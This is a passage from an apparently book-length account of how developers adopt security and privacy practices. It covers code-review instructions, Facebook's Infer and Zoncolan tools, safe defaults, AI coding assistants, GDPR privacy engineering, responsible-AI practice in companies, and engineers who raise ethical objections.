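| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Counting both flaws together, the detection rate rose from 12% without an instruction to 54% with one, a factor of about four and a half. Braz and colleagues say that reviewers with an instruction were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio.

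Neither checklist made a statistically significant difference beyond the instruction. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points, so a checklist might still help a little. But almost a third of the reviewers given the shorter checklist missed the MD5 problem, even though the researchers had written that checklist with the two flaws in mind. Many reviewers who missed the problem didn't know enough to answer the question they were given, and one had noticed MD5 but thought it was a good choice.

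The explanations from the group without an instruction show what the instruction changed. Some had focused on whether the code was readable and well organized. Three thought that finding the MD5 flaw was somebody else's job. The only one who spotted the logged password worked at a bank that sent its staff warning emails about that mistake, which is weak evidence for training based on a company's own accidents.

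An instruction is easy to add, but its effect may fade with repetition. These reviewers read it once, immediately before a single review. A developer who sees the same sentence above every change for a year will probably stop noticing it. The experiment also did not measure how long the benefit lasts or whether reviewers who were looking for security problems missed more bugs of other kinds.

### Where the warning appears

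A warning from a tool works rather like an instruction, but it names a particular line of code. Facebook discovered by accident that a warning's effect depends heavily on when the developer sees it. In 2013 the company bought the startup behind Infer, a tool that, like cppcheck, analyses code without running it. Infer can follow a chain of events through many parts of a program, and it traced one bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, through 61 steps.

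At first, Infer checked the whole Facebook app for Android every night and produced a list of problems. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team had worked hard on accuracy and thought fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms, but the developers fixed almost none of the problems they were assigned.

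The team then had Infer check each change when a developer submitted it for code review, and post its warnings as comments alongside those of human reviewers. The fix rate rose to over 70%, though the analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same.

Facebook's developers gave two main reasons why warnings work better during code review than in a nightly list. The first was the effort of switching tasks. A developer who receives a warning about old code has to put aside her current problem, work out what the old code was doing, and later return to what she was working on. During code review she is already thinking about the code in question. This only works if the tool is fast, so Facebook aimed for 15 to 20 minutes per change. The second reason was that it can be hard to find the right person to fix a bug on a nightly list, because whoever wrote the code may have moved to another project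 or left the company. A comment on a new change nearly always reaches the person who caused the problem.

The switch from a nightly list to code review comments was not a controlled experiment, and it changed more than the timing of the warnings. The list covered old bugs in an app that already worked on people's phones, whereas the comments covered new ones. Colleagues could also see whether a developer had ignored a comment. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from timing and how much from this visibility. The distinction may not matter to a company that only wants more bugs fixed, since moving the warnings into code review provides both.

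By 2019, Facebook's developers had fixed more than 100,000 problems found by Infer. Infer mostly warns about crashes and other reliability problems, and the company built a second tool, Zoncolan, for security. Zoncolan follows untrusted data, such as text that users type, through more than 100 million lines of code to places where it could do damage. Missing a security flaw is worse than missing a minor bug, so Facebook accepts more false alarms from Zoncolan but keeps most developers from seeing them. Zoncolan comments directly on a code change only when it finds a kind of flaw that it identifies very reliably. Less certain warnings go to a security engineer on call, and the rest go into a list for specialists. Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, more than either manual reviews or outside researchers did.

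Facebook's engineers also adopted one analysis because they needed it for their own work. In 2016 the Infer team was developing an analysis to detect data races, a type of timing fault related to the one that injured patients at Tyler. Developers of the Android app heard about it and asked for it early, because they were about to let different parts of the app run at the same time and expected data races. They fixed more than 2,500 in the year to March 2018. In Rogers's terms, the analysis had an obvious relative advantage, since one of the engineers thought the project would not have been feasible without it.

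A prompt warning still has to be understandable. NC State University's *Researchers Tackle Issues Surrounding Security Tools for Software Developers* describes a study in which ten developers used a security tool on code with known flaws. The tool often suggested several fixes but gave little information about their pros and cons, which made it hard to choose. Warnings with good advice do better. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an experiment with 53 GitHub users that put security advice inside a programming library, where 73% of the participants who received a warning improved their insecure code.

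### Defaults that need no awareness

Developers avoid a flaw most reliably when their programming language or framework makes it impossible to write. The Zoncolan team reviewed Facebook's past security incidents for bugs worth detecting and found that most could no longer happen for this reason.

One example is cross-site scripting. An attacker types code into a comment box, the website displays it as part of the page, and other visitors' browsers run it. Developers who prevent this by hand have to neutralize user input everywhere it appears on a page, and a single omission can let an attacker in. Facebook's developers instead began to build pages with XHP, an extension to their programming language that treats text from users as text and never as code. A developer who uses XHP in the normal way avoids cross-site scripting even if she does not know what that attack is.

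In the password studies, freelancers who chose the hash function bcrypt got a salt automatically, because the library adds one. Of the 17 who used other hash functions that did not require a salt, only three added one. The developers who picked bcrypt may have been better informed, but their passwords would have been salted whether or not they knew about salting.

A safe option protects software much less when developers have to select it than when it is the default. In a 2007 programming contest, nine professional teams had 30 hours to build the same web application. A later analysis of their code found that automatic protections in the frameworks were generally effective against flaws. But many of the frameworks had built-in support for storing passwords safely, and the teams did not use it, just as the students ignored Spring's function ten years later.

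Defaults cannot prevent every flaw. In 2017 Naiakshina and colleagues could not find a framework that stored passwords safely by default. They thought this was probably because a framework handles a password like any other text, and it can hardly stop a developer from saving text. Defaults work best for flaws that a program can detect without information about what the data means.

Protecting people from a danger they have never noticed also carries a risk, because they may remove the protection without knowing what it prevents. AECL left many of the Therac-20's interlocks out of the Therac-25 without knowing that they had been masking a software fault. Someone in the organization has to remember what a default is for, but this takes far less training than every developer would need without the default.

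### Code from AI assistants

An AI assistant could be a safe default if it wrote secure code even when developers didn't ask for it. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, tested this by repeating the password experiments with 21 students and 80 freelancers. They randomly assigned participants to one of four groups, which were told to use an AI tool of their choice, to store passwords securely, to do both, or neither.

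Many participants used AI without being told to. They tended to focus on getting the program to work, as in the earlier experiments, and often neglected security unless the task mentioned it. A security instruction made the freelancers' code significantly more secure, and telling them to use AI as well did not weaken this effect. Freelancers given both instructions also wrote more secure code than those who did not use AI, but this comparison is less reliable because some of those who worked without AI had chosen to.

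These results suggest that AI assistants changed where developers got their code more than what they asked for. In the earlier student experiments, everyone who stored passwords securely had copied their code, so the instruction worked mainly by sending students to look for secure code to copy. Yardim and colleagues found that participants distrusted AI on security, partly because its advice might be out of date, but often pasted in its code anyway.

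In an older study that they cite, 47 students and professionals worked on security-related tasks. Those with an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Sceptical participants who wrote precise requests wrote code with fewer flaws.

Coding assistants have become far more capable since these experiments. The students in the 2026 study did their task between August and November 2023. They also wrote the requests and assembled the program themselves, whereas a coding agent can now write, test and submit a whole feature. The password experiments therefore cannot show how often a current agent writes secure code unprompted.

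The password-storage results give companies a reason to put security requests in writing. Somebody has to repeat the request to human developers for each task, and they may start to ignore it. A company using an AI agent can instead add the request once to the standing instructions that apply to every task. The agent's output still needs checking, because the instruction to store passwords securely has also led to the use of Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

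## Privacy engineering before and after the GDPR

A hospital can encrypt every patient record and still violate its patients' privacy, for example by keeping the records for decades or using them to sell vitamins. Protecting privacy means keeping outsiders away from data, as security does, and also limiting what the organization holding the data may do with it, so an engineer may have to protect people from her own employer.

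Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has backed those limits with heavy fines. Researchers interviewed developers about privacy before and after the law took effect, and the interviews give some idea of how a strict law affects engineers.

### Privacy by design

Many privacy laws share principles that go back to a 1973 US government report. Organizations should tell people what data they collect, ask for consent, collect no more than they need, and use it only for the stated purpose. They should also keep the data confidential and secure, and let people see and correct it.

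In the 1990s Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy regulator, developed "privacy by design", which means building privacy into a system from the start. By 2012 American regulators and the drafters of the GDPR had taken it up. Lawmakers were in effect asking engineers to put a legal value into practice without telling them how. *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (Samarin, Narla and colleagues, 2025) quotes Cavoukian's view that there is "no single way to implement" it. For example, an engineer who has to collect only the data a product needs must first find out which data it needs, and that is often a business decision.

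Privacy engineering is the work of turning such principles into software. In the invented hospital, the AI assistant that drafts medication instructions needs a patient's weight, age and other drugs, but not her name or address. An engineer can remove the name and address before the request leaves the records system, and can delete old drafts on a schedule. At 50,000 drafts a month, the system would hold 3 million after five years if it kept everything, but about 150,000 if it deleted each draft after 90 days, so a thief would get far fewer. But if the hospital keeps its backups for a year, a deleted draft stays in them for up to another year, and restoring a backup brings it back.

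Stripping out the names is an example of privacy by architecture, because the people who run the assistant cannot look them up. The alternative is privacy by policy, which relies on staff following rules, such as one that forbids them to look.

### Developers before the law

Hadar, Hasson and colleagues interviewed 27 developers who designed software systems, most of them in telecoms or business software, for *Privacy by designers* (2017). The interviews took place in 2013 and early 2014, more than four years before the GDPR took effect.

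When asked what privacy meant, most of the 27 developers talked about security issues such as passwords, hackers and leaks. About half mentioned using data only for its original purpose, and a few mentioned consent. Only one brought up collecting less data, and nobody mentioned letting people correct their data. All of them had used encryption, but 11 could not recall ever building a privacy feature. Seventeen said dealing with privacy concerns was not their responsibility, and only six said it was.

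Hadar and colleagues concluded that developers mostly follow their employer's "privacy climate", the shared sense of what behaviour the company expects and rewards. Ten developers described a good climate, with clear guidelines, workshops or a privacy officer. The other 17 felt they had to go along with habits that harmed privacy, often against the company's own written policy. One said the company ought to delete obsolete data but never did. Another sometimes wondered whether collecting certain data was legal, but said, "once I'm told to leave it, I go along with the organization".

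These are the developers' own accounts, and developers who neglected privacy have a reason to blame their employers. But an earlier survey of IT professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands found the same deference. Three-quarters said they would carry out a decision about personal data that they disagreed with, and 12% said they would refuse.

A lawsuit did change one telecoms firm's behaviour. The firm had given a customer's call records to his wife, who learned from them that he was having an affair. After being sued, it wrote a procedure for checking who was asking for such records. The procedure dealt with the leak that had cost the firm money, and the developer who told the story described it as self-protection.

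*Engineering Privacy by Design* (Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich, 2018) reports long interviews with six senior engineers from global software companies and research institutions. Five of the six called privacy important at some point, but 188 of their 243 comments about it were negative or sceptical, listed difficulties, or assigned the responsibility to someone else. One engineer called explaining things to a company lawyer "a nightmare".

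A survey of 124 engineers by the same research group helps to separate the possible obstacles.

| What the engineers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Privacy engineering is useless | 10% |
| They do not know enough to do it | 26% |
| They are not responsible for it | 37% |
| They do not like doing it | 40% |
| They lack the autonomy to build in privacy controls | 52% |

If these answers are right, training would help about a quarter of the engineers, while half would need more say over what they build. The sample came from a computing conference's mailing list, and nearly a quarter of the participants were doctoral students, so ordinary developers may know less.

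### Privacy officers and the engineers below them

Some large companies had appointed chief privacy officers well before the GDPR. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2011) interviewed American privacy officers whose peers considered them leaders. According to Samarin and colleagues, the main lesson from 53 such interviews was that companies protected privacy better when they placed specialists inside their business units and made them personally responsible for it.

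The two researchers later extended the project to Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They told Solove, a privacy law scholar, that they had also interviewed engineers at the same firms, as well as regulators. According to the publisher's summary of their book, *Privacy on the Ground*, companies in more rule-bound countries such as France and Spain tended to develop compliance processes instead of building privacy into their work. That was a discouraging sign for the GDPR, which would bring detailed rules to the whole European Union.

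Privacy officers respected by their peers probably work for unusually careful companies, and they may not know what programmers do. Waldman (2018), a law scholar who built on this research, argued that privacy must be a priority for the engineers who do the design work.

### What the GDPR added

The GDPR took effect in May 2018. It covers companies in the EU, as well as companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

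The GDPR imposes a legal duty of data protection "by design and by default". A company has to build privacy principles into a system as it designs it, and by default it may use only the data that each purpose requires. In many circumstances, people can also demand that a company erase their data, so engineers have to write software that can find and delete it.

A company must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale use of health records. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks to people and the measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before it starts. *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (Iwaya, Babar and Rashid, 2022) explains how engineers usually do such an assessment. They draw a diagram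 of where personal data goes, check the system against the privacy principles, list the threats and choose a control for each. The hospital's diagram should include an arrow from the drafts to the backups, where an engineer would notice that her deletion schedule was incomplete.

The third feature is the fines, which for serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with €1 billion in revenue therefore risks a fine of up to €40 million, and one with €10 million could in theory be fined twice its revenue. The maximum is half as high for neglecting the design duty or the impact assessment. People can also claim compensation for harm. Regulators had issued at least 1,300 fines by November 2022, and the total value of fines had passed €5 billion by 2025.

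The company pays GDPR fines, so the law affects a developer mostly through her employer. If Hadar and colleagues were right that organizational climate shapes how developers handle privacy, that could be enough to change her work, provided that managers ask for software that protects privacy and not only for proof of compliance.

### An experiment with 30 developers

Interviews after 2018 suggest that awareness has improved. Iwaya and colleagues spoke to 30 practitioners from nine countries and concluded that they knew more about privacy than those in earlier studies, and that laws such as the GDPR had influenced their behaviour and their companies' cultures. But their companies mostly handled privacy project by project, without a system, and encryption was still far more common than other protections. The researchers compared their interviews with earlier ones by other researchers in different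 countries and industries, so the improvement is only an impression.

In *Sorry for bugging you so much*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) paid 30 professional developers in Germany €315 each to work on a prototype health app for up to five hours. They randomly assigned the developers to three groups of ten. The first group's instructions did not mention privacy. The second group's instructions asked for solutions that complied with privacy rules. The third group got the same request as the second and could also message a certified data protection officer.

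Three of the tasks had a hidden privacy problem. In one, a user had asked for their data to be deleted, but the app also kept it in backups. A search tool for past treatments would show every doctor the records of every patient unless the developer restricted access. An advertising email tool needed a way to check who had consented.

| Fully compliant solutions | Privacy not mentioned | Asked to comply | Asked to comply, expert available |
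|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user, including from backups | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Restrict the doctors' search | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Check consent before sending advertisements | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All three tasks | 1 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

Only 11 of the 90 solutions fully complied with the law. Some of the other 79 were merely unfinished, since only 58 of the 90 worked. But even if all 11 compliant solutions worked, about four in five of the working solutions did not fully comply.

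The request to comply helped much less than the request for secure storage had helped students in the password experiments, although the groups here are too small for a precise comparison. A plausible reason is that a developer can protect passwords by copying a standard function, but nobody can write one that decides which doctors should see which records. For that, the developer has to think about how people will use the particular app.

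The deletion task shows how little awareness alone can achieve. The researchers had first made everyone repair the app's backup function so that they would know it existed. In interviews afterwards, ten developers said that the user's data had to be deleted from the backups too, but only two of them had done it. Another developer deleted every backup, which removed the user's data but also everyone else's backed-up data.

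Only four of the ten developers who could consult the expert asked whether their work complied. Developers often feared being a burden. The two in this group who cleared the backups correctly had both contacted the expert, although only one had asked about backups. The expert may have helped partly by being available, since developers may take the request more seriously when they know they can consult a specialist.

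There is no comparable experiment from before 2018, so this one can't show whether developers had improved. Half the participants had three years of experience or less, and a real company might have caught some of the mistakes in a later review. The study took place in a controlled lab, partly because AI assistants were becoming popular, so it is a poor guide to developers who now work with coding agents.

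### Lawyers, coordinators and programmers

Few developers read the GDPR to find out what to build. They usually get privacy requirements from someone else. *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that* (Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues, 2024) studied how this happens through interviews with 10 developers, 10 privacy experts and 10 coordinators, such as product managers, recruited in 2022 through a website for freelancers.

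In the most common arrangement, an outside expert wrote the requirements and was no longer available for questions, and a coordinator passed them to the developers, who had to work out what they meant. When the researchers showed participants a requirement for "access control" on a database table, seven of the ten developers said that somebody would first have to define it. One coordinator pointed out a problem with a seemingly simpler requirement, a limit on how long to keep data. Restoring a backup would bring back a deleted form, which most developers in the later experiment missed.

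Few of the ten experts checked the result themselves. Eight relied on what other employees told them, and five said they lacked the technical skill to check. One said of the requirements, "It's normally just sent out and then that's it." Five experts thought correct implementation was the developers' responsibility, but most of the developers whom Hadar and colleagues interviewed had thought privacy was someone else's job. A requirement could therefore easily end up with nobody responsible for it.

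Eight of the experts named fear of fines as a main reason for getting privacy right, and four developers said their main motive was to comply with the law. The sample probably makes communication look worse than it is in a typical company, because freelancers often miss the conversations that employees have. Those who worked freelance or part-time did report more trouble getting information.

### More jobs or more documents

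One reading of this history is that the law created jobs and made companies pay attention. In 2010 a researcher wrote that there "doesn't yet appear to be such a thing as a privacy engineer". Samarin and colleagues interviewed 27 people in the United States who considered themselves privacy engineers, and 17 had the phrase in their job title. They review designs before release, look for privacy threats, and turn laws such as the GDPR into technical requirements. Some also verify that a product team has fixed the problems they found, which the experts in the 2024 interviews could not do.

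The GDPR does not fully explain the demand for privacy engineers. Companies were already struggling to fill such jobs in the early 2010s, and by 2025 twenty American states had comprehensive privacy laws. The jobs also seem to be concentrated in very large companies, since half of these engineers worked for organizations with at least 100,000 employees. Even there, many found that privacy conflicted with the wish to collect more data or release features quickly. Some said that their employer judged them by the absence of privacy incidents, which makes it hard to prove that their work made a difference. Rogers described the same problem with preventive innovations.

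The other reading is that the law led companies to put effort into documents. For *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy?*, Saha, Stäcker and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 developers in the EU and Britain about whether their software did what its privacy policy promised. Several thought their companies cared more about having a policy that looked flawless than an accurate one. A senior architect at a large British media company said the lawyers' main motive was to protect the business, not the user. A developer at a German property company had to take the initiative in bringing new tools to the legal department, and believed they would otherwise have gone online unchecked.

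The same interviews contain evidence for the first reading. Developers asked for approval before collecting new kinds of data, recorded where data went, and tested whether the software met privacy requirements. At a small German healthcare company, one developer considered software unfinished until its data documentation was complete. Such documentation can change the engineering because it has to describe what the code does and the team can't release the product without it.

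The strongest evidence of paper compliance comes from studies that compared privacy policies with the data that apps and websites collected. Saha and colleagues cite a series of these studies, nearly all of which found mismatches. A frequent cause was advertising or analytics code from another company, which collected more data than the policy disclosed. The mismatches show that many policies are inaccurate, but not that the GDPR is the cause, since companies might have written equally inaccurate policies without it.

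The evidence that privacy now gets more attention comes mainly from interviews, often with people who volunteered to talk about it, while the evidence from code is much less favorable. Both can be accurate, because the law reached legal departments and specialists first. A regulator can read an impact assessment in an afternoon, but needs engineers and access to the system to check whether deleted data survives in a backup. A company that fears a fine will probably start with the documents the regulator is most likely to read.

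Whether the law also changes the code seems to depend on developers having someone within easy reach who understands both the rules and the software. Bamberger and Mulligan's privacy officers had reported better results from specialists inside the business units. In the German experiment, the group that could message an expert produced seven compliant solutions, while the group that was only asked to comply produced three. Small companies can rarely afford such a person. A developer at a British startup told Saha and colleagues that a specialist, if the company brought one in, might "rip everything up".

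## AI product teams since 2018: what studies of practitioners found

In 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, most technology companies began working on "responsible AI", which covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability in AI products. Engineers had a privacy law backed by heavy fines, but for much of the rest they had statements of principle. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, cite a count of 84 sets of principles and note that it was very unclear how to put them into practice.

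To assess fairness in particular, engineers have to look for differences that an overall error rate hides. In the invented hospital, the AI assistant writes 5 dangerous drafts among 50,000 a month. Suppose 5,000 of the drafts are for children, including 3 of the 5 dangerous ones. A child's draft is then 13.5 times as likely to be dangerous as an adult's, although the overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. A fairness test compares the rates for different groups, so an engineer who never thinks to run one will not notice the difference.

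### What the evidence consists of

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of how people in companies practice responsible AI. They included only peer-reviewed papers whose researchers studied practitioners directly, for instance through interviews, surveys or workshops. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, and followed citations until they found no new papers. The number of papers grew from 2 in 2019 to 49 in 2024.

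Most of this evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with 27 participants on average, and only two papers report controlled experiments. Such accounts can be unreliable, as the freelancers in the password study showed.

The participants are also mostly Western, and only 9 papers included anyone from Asia. (The review gives conflicting figures for the share of studies that included Americans, about 80% in one passage and 38% in another.) Few of the studies deal with generative AI, and the search ended in August 2025, so the review contains little evidence about teams that now build products out of chatbots and agents.

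Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine have published papers of the kind they reviewed. They know the field well. They might be inclined to see progress in it, but they report a great deal of failure.

### From advocates to job titles

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or transparency as part of their work until a researcher asked. Some believed their work raised no such issues. Privacy was the main exception, because of the GDPR and a similar law in California. Even so, developers tended to connect privacy with software in general rather than with AI.

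Any checking usually depended on an individual advocate who did it on top of another job. Developers found biases "by happenstance" or discussed them in "water cooler conversations". Staff at one company were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities", which is a different task from looking for harm. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI, who similarly reported that nobody was accountable for the results and that managers acted only under outside pressure. Company-wide methods for finding problems in advance existed but were not yet widespread.

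From 2023 on, researchers describe something more organized. Companies had created posts such as responsible AI engineer and AI ethics specialist. Some had turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists backed by internal audits, and some required AI products to meet set risk thresholds before release. Three tasks show the change best:

| Task | Studies up to 2022 | Studies from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
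| Testing for fairness | Often not done, or done after a public incident | In-house procedures at many companies; a habit for some developers |
| Explaining how a model reaches its results | Improvised, with little guidance | Formal requirements, some from regulators or clients |
| Documenting data and models | Frequently missing | More standardized; part of some employees' performance targets |

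Practitioners had also begun to use published toolkits and documentation templates that few participants in the earlier studies had heard of. They involved users more often, but usually only after the team had settled the main features.

In April 2025 techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, published a report calling responsible AI practitioners a new professional class. According to a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute website, a working group of about 40 members, from data specialists to chief ethics officers, produced the report. These are the people with the most to gain from being seen as a profession, though the report also discusses the difficulties of formalizing one.

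The findings of early and late studies may differ partly because researchers interviewed different kinds of people. In 2019 many companies had no responsible AI specialist to interview. By 2024 researchers could recruit specialists by job title, and specialists will describe more procedure than an ordinary developer encounters.

### Whether awareness rose

*Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) reports interviews with 55 AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, 26 people took part in both rounds. Regardless of how much they had worked on AI ethics themselves, they thought it had come to be taken more seriously.

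This result is the strongest evidence of change in the review because the same developers were interviewed twice, so a different mix of people cannot explain it. But the developers had three more years of experience by the second interview, and ChatGPT had been released. Those who found the subject tedious in 2020 may have turned down the second interview. Developers can also notice colleagues talking more about ethics even if none of them has changed how they work.

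Surveys offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A larger share of practitioners considered fairness important in Marie Oldfield's 2024 survey than in a 2019 survey by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues, but the two samples differed.

Law and company policy seem to account for much of practitioners' awareness of risk. European practitioners were consistently more aware than others and often mentioned EU rules, especially the GDPR. Many Americans and Britons first took an interest when their employer announced a policy. Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four papers that compared their concerns. The rankings of fairness and transparency, which no comparable law covered, differed between papers.

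People sometimes disagree about what counts as awareness. In a 2023 comparison by Di Di, American technology workers worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness, but those answers could equally reflect a different view of what the technology does.

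*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) tempers the more hopeful accounts. Its researchers spent much of 2023 inside a company that wanted to introduce responsible AI processes throughout the organization. They sat in on eleven governance and project meetings, watched a governance specialist work with a data scientist, and interviewed staff. They had expected to help improve the company's tools, but found that resistance from practitioners was a more pressing problem. The company had a governance team, a process and tools, yet practitioners felt the process had little to do with them, and some data scientists thought none of it concerned their model. The researchers warn against generalizing from one company, although colleagues elsewhere had told them similar stories.

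### Missing expertise

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including those whose job was responsible AI, lacked the expertise for this work. More than 120 also report that companies gave it lower priority than building and releasing products, so at least half of the papers must report both problems. The counts combine all years, so they cannot show whether either problem is becoming less common.

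In a 2022 study by Deng and colleagues, practitioners tried to make a model treat men and women fairly by removing the column recording each person's sex, a common mistake among people who lack the relevant expertise. This seldom works, because a model can often infer sex from other information, such as occupation or purchases. It also makes the problem harder to find. If the hospital's engineers deleted patients' ages from their test records, children would still get more dangerous drafts, but nobody could count them.

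These practitioners knew about the risk and had acted on it, so an employer that measured only awareness, or asked only whether the team had dealt with bias, would have counted them as a success.

Knowledge also gets lost between departments. Engineers struggle to explain test results to managers and lawyers, who in turn struggle to translate principles into instructions that engineers can follow. Developers had the same difficulty with privacy requirements that lawyers wrote for the GDPR.

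Generative AI has widened the gap. If a model only accepts or rejects loan applications, a team can compare acceptance rates across groups. A chatbot can write almost anything to almost anyone, so the team must first decide what counts as an unfair answer and whom it might harm. Practitioners told researchers they struggled with both questions. Designers and policy staff also found generative systems more opaque than earlier ones, particularly when their company had not trained the model.

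Many of the papers recommend more teaching at universities, more training at work, or both. Michael Madaio and colleagues found in 2024 that practitioners learned much of what they knew on the job, from mentors and peers. This fits the security tools survey's finding about learning from colleagues. But new specialists can't learn this way at a company that has no experienced colleagues to learn from.

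### Why the product comes first

Responsible AI staff usually have to work within a schedule and budget that the product team sets. Participants in several studies said they had time for only a superficial check, which is most likely to miss rare harms. If 6 in 10,000 of the hospital's drafts for children are dangerous, an engineer would need to examine about 10,000 drafts to find six, and the hospital takes two months to produce that many. Few managers will delay a release for two months to confirm a problem that may not exist.

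The teams are also small. Companies tend to assign engineers to the core product first, which leaves few to test its effects. Those who do take on work outside their role, and many papers mention burnout. Practitioners also described colleagues who avoided responsible AI and chose projects with better resources, which helps keep the teams small.

Even a team with enough people may not know who is responsible for what. Researchers found companies where nobody clearly owned the documentation. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found that technology companies reorganize teams so often that ethics staff lose touch with the people and knowledge they depend on. They concluded that raising an ethical problem under these conditions carries great personal risk, especially for people from marginalized backgrounds.

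Two well-known cases show how insecure these jobs can be. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru, who was trying to publish a paper on the environmental damage and bias that large language models could cause. Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying that individual staff had moved into product teams. This looks similar to the arrangement that Bamberger and Mulligan's privacy officers recommended, but a specialist who belongs only to a product team, unlike Microsoft's security buddies, has no central team to support her when she tells her manager that the product is not ready.

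Product teams face a different difficulty when they buy components, since the model may come from one company, the data from another and the hosting from a third. The model's developer cannot see how the product's users fare, and the product team cannot see how the developer trained the model. In the hospital's case, only the hospital has the patient records needed to test whether children get more dangerous drafts, and only the developer can retrain the model, which might be necessary to correct it. Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can no longer see who decided what.

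More than 100 of the papers describe the available guidance as too abstract or general for the work at hand. An instruction to make an assistant fair, for example, does not specify what an engineer should test or when. Jacques Bughin surveyed over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe in 2024 and found that their companies still struggled to apply guidelines published by big technology firms, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development.

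Startups have the same problems and less money. In a 2021 study by Keeley Crockett and colleagues, people at small firms recognized that they ought to check their models for bias, but they were busy keeping the business alive and had no dedicated team to do it.

### What persuades managers

Staff who want more time or people for responsible AI have learned to appeal to managers' existing worries. Citing the law is one of the most effective ways to do this. An established legal department has a budget for keeping the company out of trouble, and when an engineer presents a fairness test as preparation for a regulation, the test becomes part of that department's job as well as her own.

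Many of the papers describe companies that wrote policies, hired staff and set up reviews before any regulation was in force, because they expected new rules such as the European Union's AI Act. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a paper about the ethics and governance staff who have joined technology companies, suggests that future regulation could help them have more effect on products. In the Bass model, expected regulation counts as outside pressure, and it can start years before the first inspection. That pressure presumably weakens if lawmakers keep postponing the rules.

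Customers can have a similar but more direct effect. In two studies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support within the company after customers asked for it. Protecting the company's reputation is a vaguer reason to act, since managers must spend money now to keep people's trust later, and the benefit is hard to see, as with any preventive innovation.

Companies persuaded by any of these arguments may do only as much as the motive behind it requires. Practitioners in many studies said that appeals to profit tended to produce superficial compliance. Some companies had adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations. Others adopted ethical practices only where these suited the business, according to a 2024 study by Emily Hadley and colleagues. Practitioners also feared that their own reviews were turning into box-ticking because they never had time to do them well.

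The motive also affects which harms get attention. A vendor that responds to its customers will fix what the hospital complains about. The hospital will complain about false alarms, which annoy its staff every day, but it may never learn that children's drafts are worse, because discovering that takes a deliberate comparison.

Still, the studies give little reason to think that companies would have done more out of conviction. Earlier, when the work depended on volunteers, many did no testing. Deng and colleagues want regulators to ask companies how they justified their trade-offs and what they did about each risk they identified. Those questions are harder to answer with a template, though a regulator would still have to check whether the answers were true.

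### Engineers who object

Most of these efforts assume that an engineer who recognizes a harm can do something about it. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption by asking software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what happened next. They received 115 survey responses in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The engineers worked at companies of every size, and many did not work on AI. Their most frequent concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

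The outcome depended heavily on how much of the business a concern called into question.

| What the engineer objected to | What happened |
|---|---|
| An error in a safety simulation for construction cranes | The organization investigated and traced it to wrongly entered data |
| An app that tracked employees' location all day | The manager shared the concern but rejected a fix as too much work |
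| Rounding that could wrongly deny homeowners insurance | The client refused a fix, and the engineer resigned |
| Telecoms equipment that he suspected was used for surveillance | He saw no way to change it and did less work |
| A company whose business was payday loans | He thought it was pointless to raise the matter |

The crane and insurance cases came from the same engineer. The insurance software rounded a property's coordinates before deciding whether it was eligible, so it could give the wrong answer for a house near a boundary. He suggested that it answer "maybe" for those houses and have someone check. This was a sound risk assessment, since he had identified a hazard, the people it would harm and an easy way to control it. The client told him she did not care, and his manager threatened to fire him. He was just as perceptive about the cranes, but there his colleagues welcomed the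 warning because a series of widely reported accidents had already put everyone on edge.

Some engineers could also risk their jobs more easily than others because they had savings, parents willing to support them, or no children. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on American work visas often have to find another job very quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. One man who worked on hospital software told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he would not endanger patients by rushing out an update. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. Other engineers refused work, and their companies hired replacements.

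Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics programmes should focus less on helping engineers spot problems and more on giving engineers the power to solve them. Their respondents chose to answer a survey about ethical concerns, and engineers whose managers quickly fixed a problem may not have thought it worth reporting. The study therefore shows how companies can block concerns, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

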